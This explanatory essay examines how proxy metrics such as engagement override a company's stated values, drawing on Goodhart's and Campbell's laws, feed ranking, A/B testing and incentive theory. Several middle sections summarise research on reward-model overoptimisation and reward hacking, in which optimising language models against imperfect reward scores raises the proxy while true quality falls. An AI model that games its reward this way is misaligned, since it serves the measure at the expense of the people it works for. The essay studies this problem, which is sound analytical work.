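# How product metrics come to override an organisation's stated values

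## What does it mean for a metric to override a stated value?

Product metrics are the numbers a company uses to judge how its product is doing, such as how many people open an app each day, how long they stay, and how often they come back. A product's *stated value* is the company's public description of what the product should do for the people who use it, such as connecting them with friends or helping them at work. Staff can't measure "connection" or "help" directly, so they rely on a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity used in place of something hard to measure.

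A metric overrides a stated value when people use the metric to decide what to build even where the two conflict, though nobody has given up the value. The phrase is figurative, since people make these decisions or write the software that makes them.

### The call centre

In the essay *Focus On Impact*, Meta executive Andrew Bosworth gives the example of a call-centre manager who wants productivity targets. The manager first targets the number of calls each person takes, and staff start hanging up on callers, who ring back and so double the count. The manager switches to customer satisfaction, and staff give everyone a refund, deserved or not. The manager then tries time spent on calls, and customers sit on hold for hours.

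The centre's stated value is solving callers' problems. The manager cannot directly observe whether a problem was solved, so the manager counts calls instead, using the count as a proxy metric. Once the count becomes each employee's goal, it is also an *optimisation target*, the quantity that a team or an algorithm works to raise, and employees hang up on callers to raise it. Whether a proxy metric is also an optimisation target depends on how people use it. If the manager counted calls only to plan next week's shifts, the count would give employees no reason to hang up.

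The refunds are the most instructive part because they show that satisfaction, though much closer to the purpose than a tally of calls, also failed as a metric. Staff could raise it more easily by giving refunds than by fixing what was wrong. Bosworth invented this case, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but he gives counterparts from Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the site. He writes that targeting clicks there leads to clickbait and targeting comments leads to quizzes.

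### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Bosworth traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which he quotes in its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original statement was narrower and concerned monetary policy.

Around 1970 Goodhart was at the Bank of England, estimating how much money the British public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending, which it did in 1971, since interest rates alone should then keep the money supply under control. Banks began to compete for large deposits by offering much better rates, and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, rose sharply in 1972 and 1973. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that his equation broke down within a couple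 of years. The equation for a narrower measure of money held up. He also noticed that such relationships were becoming unreliable in most developed countries, and that the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart proposed "Goodhart's law", which holds that any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He gives two reasons why it tends to hold. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities who set the target want to report success, so they may ignore gaming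 by others. The second reason gets less attention, but it applies equally to a vice-president with a quarterly goal.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on how governments evaluate their programmes, had reached the same idea slightly earlier and independently, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). Campbell's law states that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a department solves. Where superiors press for a high rate, officers can distort it by leaving complaints unrecorded. They can also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to many unsolved break-ins, some of which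 he probably did not commit.

The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about the spread of auditing in British universities. It is the broadest of the three, covering any measure, and it gives no mechanism. Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relationship between two quantities, while Campbell's is about people under pressure and the damage to their work. In the call centre, the number of calls taken stops being evidence of problems solved, which is Goodhart's point, and callers get worse service than they did before anyone counted calls, which is Campbell's. Campbell's point matters more for products. The short note *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks, who thinks that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell.

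*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier count of at least four mechanisms, each with its own mathematics, by which a useful metric goes wrong under heavy use. None of these formulations covers whether people forget the metric's purpose, abandon it, or still believe in it while they work to improve the number.

### How a platform turns a purpose into a feed

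On a large platform the chain is longer than in a call centre, and software handles part of it. The usual proxy metrics are forms of *engagement*, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and minutes of use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item and counts return visits separately, as retention. In everyday usage, "engagement" covers both.

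In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason why companies use engagement rather than something closer to what they say they want. A company may care about revenue, happy users and perhaps civic life, but those goals don't help software choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace how that small choice affects the larger goal. Engagement can be measured at once, for every post. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) spells out the assumption behind using it, that behaviour is a useful guide to what people want, need or value. The guide is imperfect because, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) points out, people comment both on posts they like and on posts they can't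 stand, and a bare count of comments mixes the two.

A *ranking algorithm* is software that predicts how each user will respond to each item and orders the feed accordingly. First the platform removes posts that break its rules and picks out a manageable set of candidates. Then it gives each candidate a score, in the simplest design by multiplying the predicted probability of each response by a weight and adding up the results:

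score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

In an invented example, a feed ranks posts using a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a comment. A certain user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a quarrel about parking and a 12% chance of commenting on it, so the quarrel scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and ranks first. If somebody at the company cuts the weight of a comment to 1, the photo scores 0.32 and the quarrel 0.17, so the photo ranks first. The order changes only because of the new weight, and the choice of weights reflects a view about what matters.

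Cunningham and colleagues report that in real systems the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms, and a last step reorders the list, for example to avoid repetition. But the weighted combination at its core is common. In the code that the social network X publishes for its main feed, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released that version in January 2026.

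Companies settle most questions about product changes with an *A/B test*, a randomised experiment that gives two groups of users different versions of the product and compares the metrics. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order. After ten days, those users were spending 3% less time on the site, and their time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the feed caused the drop. Whether the company ships a change depends on its *launch rule*, the written or unwritten standard of metric results that the change must meet. The new feed would fail a rule based on time spent, but that metric doesn't show whether users were glad to have the time back.

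Many technology companies set team goals using *objectives and key results*, or OKRs. The investor John Doerr presented them to Google's leadership in 1999, when the company was less than a year old, according to GV's *How Google sets goals*. An objective is an ambition in words, and the key results under it are measurable. According to Google's *Set goals with OKRs*, teams grade each key result from 0 to 1.0, a grade of 60–70% is the "sweet spot", and anyone who regularly scores full marks should aim higher. A feed team might write "help people feel closer to their friends" as the objective and "raise comments per user by 10%" as a key result. The objective states the team's purpose, and the key result is a proxy for it. The whole company can see both, but the team grades only the key result.

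Put together, these pieces form a ladder. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximise" something:

| Level | What it settles | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company or team goal | What counts as success overall | Daily users, revenue, quality |
| Comparison over 6–12 months with users who did not get the new features | Whether a team met its goal | Change in daily users, views of items, quality |
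| Launch experiment of 1–2 weeks | Whether a feature ships | Change in clicks, views of items, quality |
| Ranking formula | Which post a user sees first | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

"Quality" here means a score for the item itself, such as how informative or how spammy it is. It appears at every level, which suggests that platforms consider more than clicks. But the time horizon shrinks at each level down, from months to weeks to a single glance. The stated value, as written, doesn't appear at any level. It can affect a decision only if a metric reflects it, or if someone involved in the decision brings it up and the others listen.

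### Drift, and what "silent" claims

*Drift* is the gradual process by which a proxy metric replaces the stated value in decisions, without an announced change of purpose. Suppose a team tests a new kind of notification. Daily visits go up, but users surveyed call the notifications a nuisance. If the team ships it, that one launch is weak evidence of drift, because the nuisance may have been small. If the team ships every such change that raises visits, whatever users say in the survey, then neither the survey nor the value it was meant to protect affects what the team builds. Most launches provide no evidence either way, because the metric and the value support the same decision. Evidence of drift has to come from cases where they conflict.

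The process is silent in the limited sense that the stated value stays in place while decisions stop depending on it. The mission statement remains on the website, and staff may sincerely believe it. The process can be silent even when employees object loudly to one launch after another, because the company never holds a meeting to change its purpose.

Bosworth's essay describes how people could live with this. He writes that staff watch what the company celebrates and rewards, and follow those cues "even if they don't believe it is the right thing to do", without cynicism or petty self-interest. Those who do not feel safe arguing for a change quietly work to succeed within the existing system. His example is Meta's slogan "Focus on Impact", which a growing number of staff took to justify a focus on short-term gains, though the words do not imply that. Bosworth considers this a misreading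 and credits Meta with a long-term view, as an executive might be expected to do. Whether he is right about Meta hardly matters for the definition of drift, because the slogan's wording stayed the same while its meaning in practice changed. Some employees may also mistake the measure for the thing it measures, which accounting researchers call surrogation, but drift can happen without that confusion.

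Two other situations can look like drift. In one, the company never held the value. If its founders wanted growth from the first day and wrote the mission statement as advertising copy, no decision ever depended on the value, so the metric had nothing to replace. In the other, the company's leaders hold the value but knowingly trade some of it away. They read the evidence of harm, weigh it against the revenue, and accept the loss. Because this is an open decision, someone can defend or reverse it. Users could get an identical feed in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the company's decisions once depended on the value and whether anyone later weighed it against the metric. For the large platforms, people still dispute both.

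## Why does a proxy stop tracking the goal once it is optimised?

A metric and a value can agree for years before they conflict, and efforts to raise the metric often cause the conflict. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the causes into four kinds. In *regressional* failure, selecting the highest score also selects for measurement error. In *extremal* failure, very high scores occur under conditions where the old link between metric and goal no longer holds. In *causal* failure, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In *adversarial* failure, other people with their own aims adapt to the metric. A product can suffer from all four at once, though in the mildest kind more optimisation still helps.

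### Regressional: the winner is partly lucky

Suppose a feed team builds 100 versions of its ranking formula and tests each on a small group of users. Each version has a true value to users, which nobody can see, and a test score:

metric = value + error

Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the metric has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

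To find how much of that 3.5 is value, the team can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero it reads:

expected value = metric × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected value is half the score, about 1.8. A team that could measure value directly would have found a version worth 2.5.

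So the winner delivers half the value its test score indicated and about 70% of the value of the best version available. That is disappointing but not harmful, since a version picked at random would have had an expected value of 0. Testing more versions also still helps. The best of 10,000 would score about 5.4 and have an expected value of about 2.7. A team facing only this kind of failure should keep choosing the version with the top score, but expect its true value to be lower. Testing the winner again on new users gives an unbiased estimate, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and write that "it cannot be avoided", since any inexact metric contains some error.

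### When the error has the heavier tail

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, or bell curve. The *tail* of a distribution describes how likely extreme values are. A normal distribution has a light tail, so values far from the average almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as wealth, a few values are enormous.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when a metric's error is independent of the goal, the effect of optimising the metric depends on the tails of the two distributions. If both are heavy-tailed and the goal has the heavier tail, a huge score most likely comes from huge value, so the metric is an excellent guide at the very top. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, a huge score most likely comes from a huge error, and the metric and the goal become negatively correlated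 among the top scorers. For example, most posts might get comments because people find them interesting, while a handful get 100,000 because of bots. Picking the top tenth of posts by comments would then work well enough, but picking the top one in a million would mostly select posts with bot comments.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar pair of results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, optimising the proxy ends up producing no more value than not optimising at all. Value can rise without limit if the error is instead independent of it and light-tailed.

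A good correlation in ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, under which a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal means that selecting anything narrower than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no product team's metric has.

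These results mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the metric still raises the goal, however the two are related. They call this case benign because the goal keeps improving even though the metric becomes useless for telling top scorers apart. But they also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go together with low values of the goal, and there optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. This single constructed example shows that such a collapse is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is. Products could plausibly have the same pattern, since whatever keeps people scrolling against their wishes increases the minutes they spend while lowering the value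 they get.

### Extremal: the old relationship runs out

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation goes further. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen because people fitted too simple a rule to the range they had observed, or because things really work differently beyond some point.

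A simple model of product design shows how a metric can go from tracking a goal perfectly to working against it, even with no measurement error. A team divides limited effort between usefulness, *u*, and compulsion, *c*, meaning features that keep people in the app whether or not they are glad to be there. Neither can be negative, and the limit on effort is u² + c² = 1. The metric, time spent, is u + c, and the goal, value to the user, is u − c.

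| Angle away from pure usefulness | u | c | Time spent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

The first row is the best design for users. Moving 10 degrees away from it raises time by 16%, which would look like a big success in an A/B test, but lowers value by 19%. At 45 degrees, time reaches its maximum, up 41%, and value is zero. The tradeoff is worst between 30 and 45 degrees, where time rises by less than 4% and all the remaining value is lost.

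The team had reason to trust time spent, because early on it tracked value. Suppose the young product had u = 0.5 and c = 0, and the team had effort to spare. Raising u to 1 would double both time and value, so the data from those years would show the two rising in exact proportion. Once the team has used up the easy improvements, it can increase time spent further only by reducing value.

The size of the damage depends on the assumption that compulsion actively hurts users. If it only wasted effort, so that value was just u, the 10-degree move would reduce value by 1.5% instead of 19%, and the move to maximum time would reduce it by 29% instead of 100%. Optimising time is harmless in this model as long as the team has slack, or if it can't or won't build compulsive features.

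### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes that are included.

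"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, leaving out diversity and community well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the recommender moves resources into the first two, it can reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to 20. But it can still increase its objective, so it continues to roughly 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is about 14, lower than at the start.

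In their simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss whichever two attributes they put in the objective. Picking better proxies therefore doesn't solve the problem if the objective still leaves out something important.

The theorem that optimising a proxy eventually makes things as bad as one likes has two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall very low. The guarantee no longer holds where an omitted attribute cannot fall very low or the machine can hold it constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that each step is an improvement if people frequently reset the objective to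 the attributes that currently matter most, and the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing. In practice, the difficulty is knowing which attributes those are.

### An experiment with reward models

Until 2022 researchers had often seen over-optimisation in machine learning but rarely measured it carefully, because human judgements are expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, avoided that cost by replacing the human judges with a *reward model*, which is software that scores a chatbot's answers by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard, had it label about 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller models' imperfect scores and tracked its gold score.

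It rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. They fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both helped.

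Purely regressional failure with normal error can't produce such a curve, since value would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model can learn to score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers far beyond the lengths at which that was true. Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. This suggests that the failure comes from errors dependent on value rather than from rare, extreme errors independent of it, though they tested different models from those in the 2022 experiment.

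Later work has confirmed the pattern and complicated it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in training methods that have no separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model and studied how much the amount of preference data matters. The achievable gain grows only with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the allowed distance from the original model. When the amount of data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The paper compares the process to using noisy feedback to pick the best of many draws from a normal distribution,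 which is the problem the feed team has with its 100 formulas.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of creative writing and used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered without reasoning produced the better story-writing model at its peak. One model trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then dropped to 501, below a model whose judge had received no special training. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Still, a measure's accuracy on old data was a poor guide to how well it worked as a target.

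In all these experiments the gold standard is itself a model, so the researchers could see where the gold score peaked. A company has no such score for "connection". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. The accurate forecast in the 2022 experiment doesn't refute this, because it relied on access to the gold scores.

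### Causal: raising the number by another route

Suppose an app's analysts notice that people who upload a profile photo in their first week tend to be happy with the app a year later. This is because people who already have friends on the app are more likely both to upload a photo and to stay happy. The team then makes the photo compulsory. Every new user now has a photo, but nobody is happier, and the photo no longer shows who is likely to stay happy. Photos would have kept predicting happiness if the team had only used them for prediction instead of changing the metric directly.

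Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. They distinguish it from cases where people intervene on something that affects both the metric and the goal, or on a step between them. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two tests, but one score then becomes a weaker predictor of the other. The outcome is not necessarily worse than before.

A proxy can do more damage when it treats a step towards the goal as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in that state, the best strategy under the proxy can be to stay there forever. A visit to a help site is an intermediate state, because people go there to get an answer and leave. A team that gives some credit for the visit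 itself has a reason to delay the answer.

Recommenders can also change the people whose behaviour supplies the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose taste shifts towards whatever the software has already shown. The metric gave the user's original taste the weight of 50 past recommendations, when the true figure was 5, so it understated how easily the user could be influenced. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, the metric had a strong correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest metric scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539. The gap is partly due to a scoring rule that gives very high scores to near-perfect matches, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms. But it does show how a test on fixed data can miss a failure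 that appears only once the software is in use.

### Adversarial: other people adapt

Unlike the first three kinds, adversarial failure requires people who want something other than the goal and who know or can guess the metric. They may be outsiders, such as political parties that adapted their posts to Facebook's feed, or employees whose rewards depend on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a metric for ends they already had from people responding to a new incentive that the metric's owner created. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

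*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many content producers adapt to the same ranking. (This is a different Gao from the reward-model experiment.) One language model ranked documents that answered a query, such as product descriptions or news articles. A statistical program identified the five of 25 measurable features, such as length and citation density, that best distinguished the top tenth. A second language model then rewrote a random share of the other documents, about 29% on average, to resemble the top tenth, and the process repeated with a new ranking. A third model, from another developer, scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

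After 20 rounds, resemblance to the winners had become a worse sign of quality in all six subject areas. Its correlation with quality fell by 0.068 on average, and in news it fell from 0.164 to 0.060. To check whether rewriting alone was the cause, the researchers repeated the process in three areas with randomly chosen features as the target. The correlation in news then fell by only 0.036, and in retail and debate it didn't fall at all.

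However, the documents did not clearly get worse. Average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in retail. The simulated ranking became a somewhat worse measure, as in Goodhart's version of the law, without the damage to the underlying work that Campbell described. The correlations were also weak from the start, so they could not weaken much further.

Some features of the design probably made the result milder than it would be in real life. CHASE instructed the rewriting model to preserve factual claims and invent nothing, and an audit found that 93% of rewrites passed every check. Human producers have no such instruction, and they can plan ahead and copy their rivals. Other features probably made the result stronger. The simulated producers received an unusually clear signal of what the ranking favoured, and the ranking model never changed in response, whereas a real platform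 can revise its formula when it notices producers gaming it.

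## How does a metric take over decisions inside a company?

For most product changes, a team picks an idea that fits its goals, tests it, checks the result against a launch rule, and reports the outcome to managers. Staff can bring up the company's stated value at any point, but they have to report the metric. In an invented example, a photo-sharing app's stated value is helping people keep up with their friends, and an engineer suggests filling the feed with popular posts by strangers whenever a user's friends have posted little.

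### From idea to launch

A stated value can strongly influence the decision while a product change is still only an idea. A colleague can object that people joined the app to see their friends, and the team has no data yet to counter the objection.

The team's goals then narrow the choice. Suppose this team has to raise time spent by 3% this quarter. Showing strangers' posts would probably help. A page that collects the friends' posts a user has missed would fit the stated value better, but people might catch up quickly and leave. The team puts the page off until next quarter, when they will have a new target for time spent.

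For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many of them talked about "North Star" metrics, the headline numbers a company wants every team to help raise. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, said that quarterly goals get in the way "no matter how much people want to do a good job". Someone had told him early on that getting a chief executive to make ethics or fairness part of a North Star metric would change everything.

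The team then runs a two-week A/B test, and the group that sees strangers' posts spends 0.5% more time in the app. The stated value can affect the decision at this stage only if somebody has added a measure of it, such as a survey question about whether users feel in touch with their friends. Suppose the team did include that question, and the score fell by 0.2%, well within the margin of error.

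*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the written launch rule at Spotify, the music-streaming company. A success metric should rise, and a guardrail metric must not fall by more than a set margin. Other metrics must show no clear deterioration, and quality checks must confirm that the experiment itself worked. In the paper's illustrative example, the success metric is minutes of music played, the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, and the team also watches the share of users whose app crashes. A change that led people to play more music but enjoy it less could pass, though a team could add a measure of enjoyment. The rule only recommends whether to ship, so staff can still decide otherwise.

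Schultzberg and colleagues favour written rules because the reasoning behind launches is seldom transparent and often varies between teams. A manager can't quietly relax a written standard for a favourite project. But the rule leaves no place for an objection without a metric behind it, such as a colleague's view that strangers' posts defeat the purpose of the app.

The standard of proof can also depend on which way a change moves the metric. A feature that lowers engagement needs a convincing forecast of harm in the outside world, while two good weeks in a test are enough for one that raises it. Ali and colleagues spoke to James, a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on engagement. His job was to measure the benefits of friction, meaning features that slow users or content down. To justify friction, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without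 it than with it, and he doesn't think he saw any evidence that strong while he was there.

After strangers' posts ship, the product manager reports to a director who oversees a dozen teams and asks each one how close it is to its target. The manager mentions the 0.5% but not the survey, without meaning to mislead, because the fall in the survey result wasn't statistically significant. By the time the figures reach the chief executive, nobody above the team knows that anyone asked users about their friends.

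The same number then affects careers. Ali and colleagues found that companies were likely to judge individuals by their contribution to the North Star metrics, which rewards meeting launch deadlines more than looking into a concern that might delay a launch. Former engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that pay at Meta depended on keeping users online, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. The engineer at the photo app can cite a 0.5% gain when applying for promotion, while a colleague who had talked the team out of the change would have had no gain to cite.

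The interviews may overstate how often objections fail. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, and most of those who agreed had the job of raising objections. Even so, the interviewees described their colleagues as largely agreeable and happy to help. Conflict arose over deadlines and targets, as one would expect if objections fail mainly because of routine and few people oppose the value.

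### A hundred small launches

The 0.2% fall in the survey score was too small to matter on its own. But suppose the app ships 100 changes over several years, and each adds 0.5% to time spent and takes 0.2% off satisfaction. The effects multiply, so after *n* launches time spent is 1.005ⁿ times its original level and satisfaction is 0.998ⁿ times its original level. If 70% of users were satisfied at the start, the totals are:

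| Launches | Time spent | Satisfaction | Share of users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5% | −0.2% | 69.9% |
| 10 | +5% | −2% | 68.6% |
| 50 | +28% | −10% | 63.3% |
| 100 | +65% | −18% | 57.3% |

No single test was likely to detect its part of the loss. Suppose 20,000 users in each group answer the survey, and the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The test can then reliably detect only falls of about 1.1 percentage points or more, but one launch causes a fall of 0.14 points. The test would flag a fall this small about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. To detect it reliably, the team would need about 1.3 million answers from each group. Time spent is much easier to test because the app records it automatically for every user.

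A guardrail on satisfaction wouldn't necessarily help, because it applies to one launch at a time. If the launch rule allows a fall of up to 1%, each of the 100 changes is well within the limit.

The company could still find the loss by comparing its ordinary users with a group that had received none of the changes. Using the same survey, it could detect the combined fall in satisfaction after about nine launches. Cunningham and colleagues report that large platforms already run such long comparisons. The loss therefore stays hidden only if the company leaves satisfaction out of them.

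The example also assumes that every launch lowers satisfaction. If some launches raised it and others lowered it, the effects would largely cancel out. Satisfaction falls steadily only if something keeps favouring harmful changes. A launch rule based on time spent can do that once the team has used up the improvements that raise both time spent and satisfaction. The team would also have many changes to choose from. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. At that rate, 100 successful launches would take about 300 attempts.

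### The Bing bug

Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, also describe a bug in an experiment on Bing, the company's search engine, that gave some users very poor results. Although the harm was obvious, the metrics improved, with queries per user rising by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who hadn't found what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now relatively more useful than the search results.

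Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, to increase its share of all web searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. Judged by queries and revenue in the experiment, the bug that worsened search results was a great success. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if such short-term figures served the long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

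To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users isn't useful in an A/B test, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since it may rise because people are struggling or fall because they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

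A hypothetical user with 20 sessions a month and 1.5 queries per session makes 30 queries. If bad results push that to 1.65 queries per session, the total rises to 33. If the user then gets frustrated and takes four of those sessions to a rival search engine, the total drops to about 26, and Bing is worse off than when it started.

Kohavi and colleagues inferred this long-term loss without measuring it, but Amazon eventually measured one. Greg Linden (2012), a former employee, recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' happiness and, in the long run, revenue.

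The new measure has problems too. For several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment longer didn't make the estimate more precise, so a team can't always get a clear answer by waiting. Sessions per user is also still a count of use. It is decent evidence of satisfaction for a search engine, because people come with a task and can easily go elsewhere, but people may return to a social feed for reasons they would rather not have. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on A/B tests, reports that Bing weighs revenue against several measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

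Bing's staff could see that the search results were bad. If a feature that somebody had designed and hoped to launch had made the results only slightly worse, it could have moved the same metrics in the same direction with much less to alarm anyone.

### Why employees follow the number

Self-interest explains a good deal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of them harder to measure than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results:

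pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

The worker weighs the expected pay against the burden of the effort and the risk that a noisy measure will come out badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where that burden depends only on total effort, however the worker divides it among tasks. In that case, a bonus for one task draws effort away from all the others.

Suppose a product needs both new features and careful checks for harm, and its value is the square root of (hours on features × hours on checks). An engineer on a fixed salary is willing to work 40 hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so spends 20 hours on each as the manager asks. The value is 20. The company then adds a bonus for features, and the engineer works 50 hours, all on features, which reduces the value to zero. The loss is total because the product is worthless without checks and the engineer doesn't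 care about them. An engineer who did care would still spend some hours on checks, so the product would keep some of its value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good, objective measures of output exist. The case for a bonus on an easily measured task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. This suits jobs like running a machine and maintaining it, which different people can do. A technology company that sets up a separate wellbeing team splits the work similarly, but both teams change the same product, and the wellbeing team may need permission from managers whose own targets depend on use.

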